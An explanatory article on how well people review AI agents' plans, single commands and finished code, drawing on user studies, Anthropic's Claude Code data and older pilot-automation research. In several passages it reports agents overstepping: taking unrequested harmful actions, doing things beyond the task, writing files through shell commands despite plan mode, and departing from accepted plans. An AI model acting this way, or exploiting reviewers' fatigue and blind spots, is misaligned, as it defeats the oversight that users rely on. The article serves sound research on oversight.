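# Human Review of AI Plans: Why It Is Hard to Judge Future Consequences from a Short Description

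## What does a reviewer of a plan have to do?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands or filling in web forms, with little help from the person who set the goal. It is built around a large language model, the kind of AI model that also drives chatbots. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), an interview study of 17 programmers, uses the term for software that "autonomously plans and acts to accomplish user goals". An agent works in a loop, which *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes for agents that write code. The model proposes an action, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model submits the task or something stops it.

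Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, which does nothing until someone relies on it, an agent's wrong action takes effect as soon as the agent takes it. In *Magentic-UI*, a report on an experimental agent from Microsoft Research, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) point out that agents can cause irreversible side effects and that their tasks may run for hours.

Many agents therefore work with a human in the loop, which means they may not take certain actions until a person has approved them. As the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), explains, the AI model makes a suggestion and a person validates or corrects it before anything happens. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) reserves the term "human on the loop" for supervisors who step in only when necessary. The European Union's expert group on AI defined human in the loop as the ability to intervene in every decision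 cycle, but conceded, in a passage reproduced in *Human Agency and Oversight*, that this is often neither possible nor desirable. An agent that takes hundreds of small actions would have to stop hundreds of times. Designers instead pick a few stopping points, and an obvious one is after the agent has planned what to do but before it acts.

EU law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but the EU's data protection supervisor warns that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself produce better outcomes (EDPS, 2025). A lot depends on what the reviewer has to work out and what information they have.

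### How plan mode works

Coding agents now commonly include this stopping point as a feature called plan mode. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, the user switches the mode on and types a request. The agent then reads files, runs commands to explore the code and writes a plan. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, edits normally stay blocked until the user approves the plan. The user can approve it and let the agent work without routine permission prompts, approve it and review each edit, or tell the agent what to change and have it keep planning.

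Other tools follow the same sequence. In Cursor's *Plan mode*, the plan opens as a file that the user can edit before clicking "Build". xAI's *Plan Mode* lets the user comment on individual lines of the plan, and the review still takes place when the user has set everything else to automatic approval. *Human Reflection*, an entry in a catalogue of agent designs from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes the same sequence for agents in general and adds the option of sending the plan to an outside expert.

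The plan is ordinary text. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) reproduces the instructions that the model receives. They ask for a plan "concise enough to scan quickly, but detailed enough to execute effectively" that includes only the recommended approach. The same text therefore has to serve both the agent and the reviewer. The agent can go back to the files for whatever the plan omits, but the reviewer has only the plan unless they open the files too.

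Ronacher also found that, at the time, only repeated instructions kept the agent from editing; its tools were not locked. According to xAI's documentation, the company's plan mode blocks the editing tools, but a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) can still write to a file. A reviewer can usually assume that nothing has happened before approval, but this is not guaranteed.

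Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* argues for reviewing a written plan before work begins, because otherwise the reviewer first sees the finished change, when rework is slow. But the first option on Claude Code's approval screen starts "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. For someone who picks it, the plan may be the last thing they examine before the work is done.

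### An example: moving a shop's customer records

The following case is invented. The owner of a small shop asks an agent to move the shop's customer records to a new database. The agent looks around and proposes five lines:

1. Create a customers table in the new database with fields for name, email, postal address and order history.
2. Copy all 12,400 customer records from the old database into the new table.
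3. Check that both databases hold the same number of records.
4. After closing time, switch the shop's programs over to the new database.
5. Keep the old database as a backup for 30 days.

The plan reads well and includes a check and a backup, but it would lead the shop to email customers who had opted out. The old table has an "unsubscribed" field that the new one lacks. At two o'clock every night, a mailing program sends the shop's offers to everyone in the customers table whose record has no mark in that field. No record in the new table has a mark, so the program emails everyone. The count in line 3 is still correct because every record arrived. The owner can use the backup in line 5 to restore the marks the next morning, but the emails will already have been sent.

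The owner could have met this fault at three different moments, with different things to look at each time.

A reviewer of a plan has to judge the proposed course of action before the agent carries out any of it. The five lines given to the owner cover the whole job, but none of it has happened yet. In *WAYPOINT*, a study of how programmers review agents' plans, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) call a plan before acceptance the agent's "forecast" of what it intends to do.

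Action approval means allowing or refusing a single step when the agent is about to take it. Here the agent would stop and show the owner the exact command that creates the new table, field by field. The owner would not see the steps before or after it, and nothing in the command refers to a mailing.

Output review means checking finished work. The owner can now compare the new table's fields with the old table's or, better, run the mailing program in test mode and count the recipients. If 900 people had opted out, the list will be 900 names longer. These checks require no foresight, but the owner must do them before two in the morning. Output review also misses anything that leaves no trace in the output. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, gives the example of an agent that reads a file of passwords while writing good code.

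A single system can include all three. In the Magentic-UI report, an employee who wants a shuttle to work first settles the booking link and pick-up spot in the plan, then approves the booking when the agent reaches that step, and afterwards checks that the agent booked the right shuttle.

A reviewer who does one of these reviews well still has to do the others. Wu and colleagues found that developers who read an agent's code carefully were not significantly less likely to approve its actions without scrutiny. Some of the programmers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated a good plan as an accurate representation of the work when reviewing the results. That is risky because an agent may not follow a plan after it is accepted. One of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed had watched an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out of the code.

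### Four steps from the text to a decision

To judge the five lines, a reviewer has to reconstruct the detail they omit, predict the consequences, compare those with what is wanted, and decide whether to approve, refuse or ask. The reviewer may well do these four steps at once. A gap in any of them is enough to let the mailing through.

To reconstruct the detail, the owner needs the list of fields in the old table. Line 1 names four sensible fields, and a reader cannot tell from them that there used to be a fifth. The owner also has to work out what "copy" does to a value that has no place to go (it disappears without an error message), and which programs "the shop's programs" in line 4 refers to. All of this is knowable, but none of it is in the plan. Felder and colleagues heard of similar real cases. One practitioner described a plan that depended on a network connection that another team's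 rules made impossible. The rule was deep in that team's wiki, and nothing in the plan pointed to it. Another practitioner said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head".

Projection means working out what state of the world the plan will lead to. The owner has to think past the switch-over in line 4, because nothing goes wrong until hours after it is finished. They must remember that a mailing program exists, that it reads this table and that it runs at night. They must also know that it treats a record without a mark as a willing recipient. If the program had been written to halt when the field was missing, the same five lines would have led to no mail that night and an error report in the morning.

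The owner then has to compare the projected outcome with what should happen. The plan moves the records, as requested. But nobody wrote down that people who had opted out should stay opted out, because it seemed obvious, so the owner has to remember that requirement at the right moment. According to Felder and colleagues, practitioners often checked whether the agent had understood their request, and not whether its proposal would work. In the terms used here, they skipped the reconstruction and the projection and only compared the text of the plan with the text of the request, a test the five-line plan passes easily.

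Finally, the reviewer has to decide. An owner who has foreseen the mailing will refuse the plan or correct it. More often, the owner probably feels only a vague unease, and it is then sensible to ask questions. "Which fields of the old table are missing from the new one?" would reveal the fault within a minute, but only someone who already suspects that fields can go missing will think of it.

How much unease should be enough to stop a plan depends on how harmful it would be to stop a sound plan or approve a faulty one. Suppose stopping a sound plan wastes one hour, while approving a faulty one leads to fifty hours of apologies and repair. If p is the chance that the plan is faulty, stopping it wastes less time on average when 50p > 1 − p, that is, when p is above 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. If the fault would take only two hours to put right, the threshold rises to one in three.

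Some plans are easier to review than the shop's. Mozannar and colleagues describe a user who wants a charger for a Surface laptop and gets a plan to look for one on Amazon. The user happens to know that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger, and changes that step. The mistake is in the text of the plan, and the reviewer needs one fact to see it. In the shop's plan, every line is correct as written, and the harm comes from a field and a program that the plan doesn't mention.

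### Catch rate and false alarm rate

Two numbers measure how well a reviewer does this job. The catch rate is the share of faulty plans that the reviewer stops, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound plans that the reviewer stops. The same measures apply to action approval, with dangerous and safe actions in place of faulty and sound plans. A question about a faulty plan counts as a catch only if the answer reveals the fault.

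The pair comes from signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists use for yes-or-no judgements on uncertain evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. It separates a reviewer's sensitivity, meaning how well they tell faulty from sound, from their response bias, meaning how readily they object. The usual measure of sensitivity is

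d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, works through two imaginary people taking a memory test, and his figures carry over directly. Reviewer A stops 84% of faulty plans and 16% of sound ones. Reviewer B stops 98% of faulty plans and 50% of sound ones. B looks far better on catches and far worse on false alarms, yet d′ comes to about 2.0 for both. They see the difference between good and bad plans equally well, and B simply objects sooner.

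For this reason, a catch rate alone can make a reviewer look better than they are. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) says that in tests where people correct an AI model's work, counting only the errors they find "rewards suspicion". In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case when they used AI models as reviewers. Across five models, the catch rate never fell below 99%, but one model also rejected 58% of the correct answers. That rose to 96% when each answer came with a long account of how carefully someone had checked it.

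An approval rate, the figure that companies can most easily collect, measures neither quantity. If b is the share of plans that are faulty, then

approval rate = 1 − [b × catch rate + (1 − b) × false alarm rate]

and one known number cannot fix three unknown ones. Take the 82% approval rate that Felder and colleagues cite for HULA, a coding tool whose plans engineers must approve. Suppose that one plan in ten was faulty. The engineers may then have stopped every faulty plan and about 9% of the sound ones. They may equally have refused 18% of all plans at random, or stopped a fifth of the sound plans and not one of the faulty ones. All three would produce the same 82%.

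Telling these cases apart requires knowing which plans were faulty, independently of what the reviewer decided. A log of approvals does not contain that information, so researchers usually get it by planting the faults themselves.

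## How often do reviewers catch the faults in what AI agents propose?

Since 2025, researchers have measured how often reviewers notice known faults in AI agents' plans, single actions and finished work. In the main test of each kind, reviewers missed most of the faults, although the catch rate reached about 60% in one smaller experiment.

### Plans for everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people, recruited online, each did six everyday tasks with an AI agent. For each task, the agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation, so no real money moved. Three of the plans were correct and three were flawed.

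The study had four groups in a two-by-two design. About half of the participants could edit the plan before the agent started, and the others had to accept it unchanged. Within each half, some then followed the agent step by step and could correct its actions, while the rest only received the result.

The flaws were subtle. In one task, the user wants to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan's second main step, "Conduct foreign exchange transactions", covers both trades in detail. But this agent turns each main step into exactly one action, so it buys the euros and never sells the dollars. The researchers had explained in a tutorial how to write steps for the agent. To find the flaw, participants had to remember the one-action rule and work out what the agent would do with step 2. This is projection, which the shop owner also needed to foresee the mailing. The plan for paying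 a credit card bill lacked a step for looking up the full card number, and the plan for a television repair ended with a step that matched none of the agent's actions.

For each plan, participants said whether they trusted that carrying it out would give a correct outcome. The researchers graded the plan's quality from 1 to 5 and compared the two:

calibrated trust = 1 if the person trusts a plan graded 5 or distrusts a plan graded below 5, and 0 otherwise

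For an unedited flawed plan, the average of this measure is the share of people who distrusted the plan, which is close to a catch rate. For a correct plan, the average is 1 minus the false alarm rate.

Across the four groups, the average score was between 0.03 and 0.27 on the flawed plans and between 0.75 and 0.97 on the correct ones. Anyone who trusts nearly every plan will score well on the correct ones, so the second range is weak evidence that people can recognise a sound plan. In the two groups that could not edit, participants distrusted about 13% of both the flawed and the correct plans, so d′ was roughly zero, and they did no better than if they had distrusted one plan in eight at random.

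Among the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor the actions, trust had little to do with whether the agent went on to succeed:

| Task | Flaw in the plan | People who trusted the plan | Runs in which the agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Two trades in one step | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | No step to look up the card | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | Last step matches no action | 90% | 44% |
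| Alarms | None | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | None | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | None | 81% | 6% |

This measure has a problem because the researchers asked people about the outcome but scored their answers by whether the plan was correct. The credit card plan counted as flawed, yet the agent usually got the right result, so the people who trusted it were not far wrong. The plan for Japan counted as correct, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request. The currency plan is the clearest test because it was flawed and always failed, and almost nine in ten of this group trusted it.

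Letting people edit the plans did not help much. Of the 121 people who could change the plans, 104 changed at least one. The currency plan's average grade rose from 2.0 to about 2.4, and the agent now completed both trades in 10 to 13% of runs. But the average grade of each of the three correct plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. In the alarm task, the agent succeeded in 95% and 89% of runs in the two groups that could not edit, and in 75% and 82% in the two that could. People who can't tell which plans are flawed will also change plans that work. One participant found the planning hard and wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

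On the trip to Japan, the gain was clearer when reviewers stepped in during execution, after the wrong itinerary had appeared on the screen. The success rate rose from about 5% to about 22%.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old when the study appeared, so its error rates are out of date. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) asked several models for 200 plans each, and GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty ones while the later GPT-5-mini produced only 5. The reviewers' behaviour still matters, and there is no obvious reason why it should have improved at the same pace. Better models may even make the job harder to take seriously, because when only 5 plans in 200 are faulty, a person who approves everything without reading is right 97.5% of the time.

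The study has other limits. The participants were crowd workers who earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result, and the money in the tasks wasn't theirs. They could not reject a plan outright. All three flawed plans were for the tasks that people considered riskier, so the effect of the flaw is hard to separate from the effect of the subject. Users had also only just learned this agent's unusual rule of one action per step. People who know the system and the subject well might do better, although trained pilots have also agreed to poor plans from a computer.

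In a newer study, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) planted the faults themselves. They gave 214 people five writing tasks with AI-made plans. Three of the plans contained one error each: a wrong step in an analysis of product reviews, a missing step in a rewrite of council minutes, and irrelevant extra steps in a news summary. Participants wrote feedback on each plan, and the researchers checked whether the feedback identified the error.

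In the raw figures, participants judged the three faulty plans less accurately than the two sound ones, which fits the earlier study. But the paper's statistical model, which adjusts for differences between participants, gives the opposite result. The model also reverses the raw ranking of the thinking prompts the researchers were comparing, so the study is weak support at best.

It also didn't test plan review alone, because participants saw a finished draft together with the plan, and the draft contained the same error. In separate interviews with 12 people, five went to the draft first and only four started with the plan, so many people apparently prefer to look at the work itself rather than a description of it.

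### One dangerous command among many

An agent usually presents a plan once per task, but it may ask for approval of single commands dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large test of how people review such commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was different, so the dangerous command could not run.

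Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, the automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. Both the testers and auto mode allowed 110 commands.

Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers, so their sensitivity is unknown. In ordinary use, Claude Code users refuse about 3% of permission prompts. On the rough assumption that the testers refused safe commands equally often, their d′ would be about 0.8, which is better than chance but well below the 2.0 of the two imaginary reviewers in the previous section.

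The catch rate also fell as sessions went on. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's earlier engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, meaning that people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly said that they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time. Someone who keeps approving may therefore be acting out of habit or time pressure, and may not trust the agent any more than before.

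Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start.

Fatigue also cannot explain most of the misses. Even early in a session, about five testers in six approved the dangerous command. If testers had stayed that alert throughout, the overall catch rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%.

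Part of the remaining problem may be what approval prompts leave out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. In one example, a short command runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but a user who approves it also approves whatever is in the script. Even a fully alert reviewer would miss the danger unless they read the script.

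*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a much higher catch rate under different conditions. In one group, 34 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping, allowing or denying each of its 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants blocked 59.6% of these seven and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

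Several things probably made bad actions easier to catch in Yan's study. The prompts described every action in plain language, including the data, the recipient or the amount of money. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants had little chance to get used to saying yes. They also only had to compare each action with the task, without working out what a command would do. Even so, extra actions that seemed helpful got through. Of the 34 participants, 30 approved a phone call to the airport that nobody had requested, while only 12 approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet. The sample was small, the session took about 11 minutes and participants had nothing of their own at stake, but the result suggests that people can do better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test.

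Anthropic's testers had nothing at stake either, because they worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. A developer whose own database is in danger might read more carefully, or might be in more of a hurry. More importantly, Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it published the result in the article that announced auto mode as the new default. A low score for human reviewers helps justify that decision. The article also doesn't list the commands, so an outsider can't judge how clear the danger was.

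Anthropic also reports evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the sessions, and users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and wrote that the check was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

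Many users have stopped reviewing at least some commands, so they can't catch faults in those commands before they run. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

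### Hidden defects in finished code

Someone who checks finished work has more evidence than someone who reviews a plan, since they can read, run and test the work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 programmers who each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it had a visible defect, where the automatic checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

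In one task, the code had to work out what each member of a gym owed. The agent's version ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants readily dealt with the visible defects, since they could not hand in a task until the checks passed. They found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 75% for the refunds task to 8% for a timetable program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

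The share of silent defects that participants fixed also rose between the study's two rounds, from 27.8% to 51.4%, after they saw how their first-round solutions had done. About 91% of attempts in both rounds included some checking beyond the required minimum, but participants recognised far more of the defects in the second. This is one of the few encouraging results in this area, though practice with the tasks may account for some of the improvement, and reviewers outside a study rarely get a list of what they missed.

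The researchers also traced where each attempt went wrong:

- In 6 of the 71 attempts, participants relied on the required checks alone.
- In 23, they made only generic checks, such as running the old example again or asking the agent to "check" its code.
- In 40, they tested something that the task's requirements made risky. Of these, 35 produced evidence that exposed the defect. Participants overlooked or misread it in 5 cases, and in 4 others they saw the defect but failed to fix it.

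Two more participants fixed a defect by reading and editing the code directly. Most of the failures happened because the programmer did not think of the case that would break the code, and so had no evidence to interpret. A person reviewing a plan also has to think of that case, but has no code to test it on.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They were only slightly more confident when they caught the defect than when they missed it. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of 12 people who checked the work of agents that operate a computer, found that a new interface helped participants find errors faster, but when they missed one, they were more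 confident that the agent had been right.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible defect, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If it holds up, one success is enough to make reviewers less careful again, so the extra care would rarely last long with a good agent, which succeeds most of the time.

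This was a laboratory study with short tasks, and at least one participant said the low stakes made checking seem less worthwhile. The paper does not report how often people doubted correct code (the false alarm rate).

Catch rates were highest for finished work, but they don't show which of the three kinds of review works best, because the studies used different participants and different faults. A forgotten refund, for example, is easier to see than a trade that an agent will silently skip. None of these studies showed the same people the same fault as a plan, as a command and as a finished result.

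### Why do users reject 39% of plans but 3% of permission prompts?

The closest thing to a comparison within one product is Anthropic's usage data for Claude Code. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of permission prompts, and presents this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more.

Users may well review plans more carefully than permission prompts, because a plan comes at a natural pause and is written in ordinary language, while permission prompts interrupt the work repeatedly. Users who turn on plan mode themselves have also shown that they want to review something.

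But people can reject a plan without having found anything wrong with it. Suppose the shop owner reads that the agent will switch the databases "after closing time" and realises that Sunday would be more convenient. The plan followed the request, and reading it helped the owner work out what they wanted. If Anthropic counts requests for changes as rejections, some of the 39% are requests of this kind.

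Plans may also deserve rejection more often than commands do, in which case someone who read both with equal care would still reject more plans. A plan bundles many decisions, and the agent makes them when it knows least about what the user wants. Most commands are routine, such as listing files or running tests, and Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe commands.

Like the approval rates in the previous section, these figures do not show how many flaws people find. Suppose one plan in ten is faulty. Users could then send back 39% of all plans by catching every faulty one and rejecting 32% of the sound ones, or by catching no faulty ones and rejecting 43% of the sound ones. They might reject some sound plans only because they had changed their minds.

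For single commands, the rejection rate is even less informative. If one command in a thousand is dangerous and two reviewers treat safe commands alike, their rejection rates will differ by only 0.1 percentage points, even if one catches every dangerous command and the other catches none. So a 97% approval rate alone is not evidence of careless clicking, although Anthropic treats it as such. The evidence for carelessness comes from the planted commands. Anthropic's earlier post put the approval rate at 93%. The rise could mean that users have grown more tired of prompts, or that the agent now proposes fewer things worth refusing.

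How participants edited plans in the study by He and colleagues is a reason to be cautious about the 39%. The flawed currency plan usually stayed flawed and the sound plans got worse, even though 86% of those who could edit changed at least one plan, which seemed to suggest close scrutiny.

Anthropic could find out more by asking users why they rejected a plan, or by checking how the approved plans turned out. It could also repeat its own experiment with plans by altering one step in a plan that a developer is about to approve for their own project, keeping the agent from carrying out the altered plan, and counting how many developers notice the change.

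## Why did trained pilots consent to poor plans from a computer?

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to route flights around storms with help from a computer. For one of the four cases, the researchers picked weather that would lead the computer to suggest a poor route. Some of the pilots took that route, even though the group came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers found no evidence that more experienced pilots did better.

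### Three versions of the same tool

Crews often change their route in the air because storms move, airports close or equipment fails. The experimental tool showed a map of the United States with the current weather and a one-hour forecast. A second screen gave the fuel and flying time for up to four routes, along with the turbulence on each leg.

Ten pilots used a sketch-only version. They built a route by clicking one navigation point after another, and the computer filled in the fuel, the arrival times and the best altitudes. Another ten had an on-request version, in which they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The remaining ten had an automatic version, which included all these tools and opened each case with a computer-made route on the map. The researchers told these ten that they could accept the route, keep the original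 one or develop their own.

All three versions gave access to the same weather data. The pilots thought aloud as they worked, so the researchers could follow their reasoning. The automatic version most resembles an AI agent's plan mode, because it showed the pilot a complete plan before they had worked on the problem.

### A route between two storms

In Case 3, the plane has just left Cheyenne, Wyoming, for San Antonio, Texas. Thunderstorms are scattered over a wide area ahead, and one on the flight path reaches 43,000 feet. The plane can climb to only 33,000 feet, so it has to go around to the west or east.

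The eastern route ran between two large, severe storms. The forecast showed it as clear, but summer thunderstorms in Texas are notoriously volatile, and these two could have merged with the plane between them. The computer did not allow for this because it treated the forecast as certain. When the limits were no turbulence and no rain, it suggested the eastern route. When a pilot allowed a little of each, it suggested the western route, which was the better choice. The automatic version used the stricter limits, so pilots who used it started with the eastern route on their screens.

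| Version | Pilots who worked out routes in more than one direction | Pilots who chose the poor eastern route |
|---|---|---|
| Sketch-only | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| On-request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the same pilots, that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. With ten pilots in each group, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time even if the design made no difference.

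The case for a real effect therefore depends on other evidence, including what the pilots said while they worked and how they behaved in the other cases. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment that the researchers ran with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who help to plan and follow flights. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith et al., 1997) draws on both groups and concludes that a suggestion shown early can change how people assess the situation and compare the alternatives. A poor suggestion can strongly influence them to make a poor decision. The paper notes that designers typically keep a person in the loop as a "safety valve" for a program's blind spots, and its results show that the program can weaken that safeguard.

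Six of the ten pilots with the automatic version rejected the eastern route. They did far better than the crowd workers did on the flawed currency plan in the study by He and colleagues. The pilots' training and a weather map they could check themselves probably helped.

### Why the researchers reject "overreliance"

As the table shows, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups. At least three of the four who took the poor route must therefore have worked out an alternative first, so they did not simply rely on the computer and accept its route without looking further.

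One of these pilots compared the computer's route with the original before he looked at any weather. He then sketched a western route and checked its turbulence. The forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet for the last third of the flight, so he dropped the western route and took the computer's. But in the debriefing, he said he would prefer the western one.

The computer also suggested the eastern route to a pilot with the on-request version, and he too sketched a western one. But he raised the altitude of one leg to avoid the turbulence that had led other pilots to discard the western route. After studying how the weather was developing, he chose the west, accepting that he might have to change the route later.

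Layton and colleagues identify two processes behind the poor choices. Several pilots rejected the western route on a single criterion, without comparing it as a whole with the eastern one. Psychologists call this strategy elimination by aspects. These pilots saw no other plausible option, so they accepted the computer's route by default. They did not appear to consider how uncertain the weather around it was.

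The turbulence comparison was also bound to favor the eastern route, because the computer had chosen that route to avoid all forecast turbulence. The route's weakness was that the forecast might be wrong, and the tool gave no figure for that risk. Carefully comparing the displayed turbulence would only have made a pilot more confident in the worse route.

Pilots can use elimination by aspects without a computer's suggestion. The one sketch-only pilot who took the eastern route chose it himself, by picking the next leg that looked best at each navigation point and never comparing east with west as a whole. He also said afterwards that the western route was clearly preferable. Both he and the pilot with the automatic version evidently knew enough to recognise the better route, but did not use that knowledge while choosing.

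### Looking at the whole route or at the next leg

In Case 1, the design of the tool affected whether pilots thought about the forecast at all. The flight was from Portland to Northbrook, and all 30 pilots went north of a line of storms. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 took the one it suggested. Of the ten who could only sketch their own routes, two chose that route and six chose one that stayed further from the storms.

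Sketch-only pilots had to pick each leg themselves, so they zoomed in on the map, and at one point they saw that the more direct leg passed close to the forecast storm. That led them to ask what would happen if the storm moved further than predicted. Most of the other pilots looked at the finished route on the national map, where it appeared to clear the storm comfortably, and did not examine that leg closely.

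Both routes were reasonable, so nobody made a mistake. But the researchers had not foreseen the difference either, though they had predicted in general terms that suggestions might lead pilots to neglect uncertainty. They admit they had "unintentionally mimicked" the pilots with the automatic version.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of searching and checking for oneself. That describes Case 1 fairly well, since none of the 20 pilots with access to computer routes worked out a route south of the storm, while four of the ten sketch-only pilots did. It describes Case 3 less well, because the pilots with the automatic version searched more than the other pilots and still made more poor choices. Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" a shallow label because it does not explain where the reasoning went wrong. Urging pilots to look at more alternatives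 might have changed what they did in Case 1, but most of those who chose badly in Case 3 had already looked at an alternative.

### When the computer's suggestion was better

In Case 2, pilots without suggestions did worse. A solid line of storms blocked a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois. The northern and southern detours were almost equally long, but the northern one had a tailwind and the southern one had a headwind. The southern detour looked shorter because the southern storm looked smaller.

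Four of the ten sketch-only pilots went south, compared with one of the on-request pilots and none of those with the automatic version. Their routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the sketch-only pilots never opened the wind display, so they did not realise they would fly into a headwind. The computer, which searched for the shortest route within its limits, had suggested going north.

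Drawing a route by hand was also difficult in Case 3. Two sketch-only pilots each made six attempts before settling on a route, and another flew around the eastern side of the storms, using 24% more fuel than the western route required. Withholding suggestions would therefore have made many flights a little worse to avoid a much more serious mistake on a few. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the computer's suggestions are poor and how bad the consequences are.

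The suggestion had no clear effect in Case 4, a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans with a single storm near Dallas. Seven of the ten pilots with the automatic version took the northern route that the computer suggested, as did five in each of the other groups. A third of all the pilots took a southern route that was three minutes longer, because the storm was drifting northeast and they wanted to stay well clear of it. These pilots had found no fault in the northern route but weighed time against risk differently.

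### Consent to actions that pilots did not foresee

Aviation researchers use the term management by consent when automation cannot act until the pilot explicitly agrees, which is the same idea as a human in the loop. Under management by exception, the automation can start actions on its own. Olson and Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots about these arrangements in *Automation Management Strategies: Pilot Preferences and Operational Experiences*. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, and most often gave control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was less critical. Of those surveyed, 78.2% said that automation had surprised them at some point.

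*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) then tested whether giving consent provides that control. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic controllers. Each descent contained a different hidden conflict that the pilot had to notice to stop the aircraft's automated systems from going ahead. Pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation act.

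Olson and Sarter (1999) define the two kinds of conflict in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*. A goal conflict is a problem with the clearance itself. For example, the clearance may break a regulation or require the crew to descend to an altitude above their current one. An implementation conflict is a problem with how the automation would carry out the clearance. The automation might do less or more than the pilot expects, or do the task in an unexpected or undesirable way.

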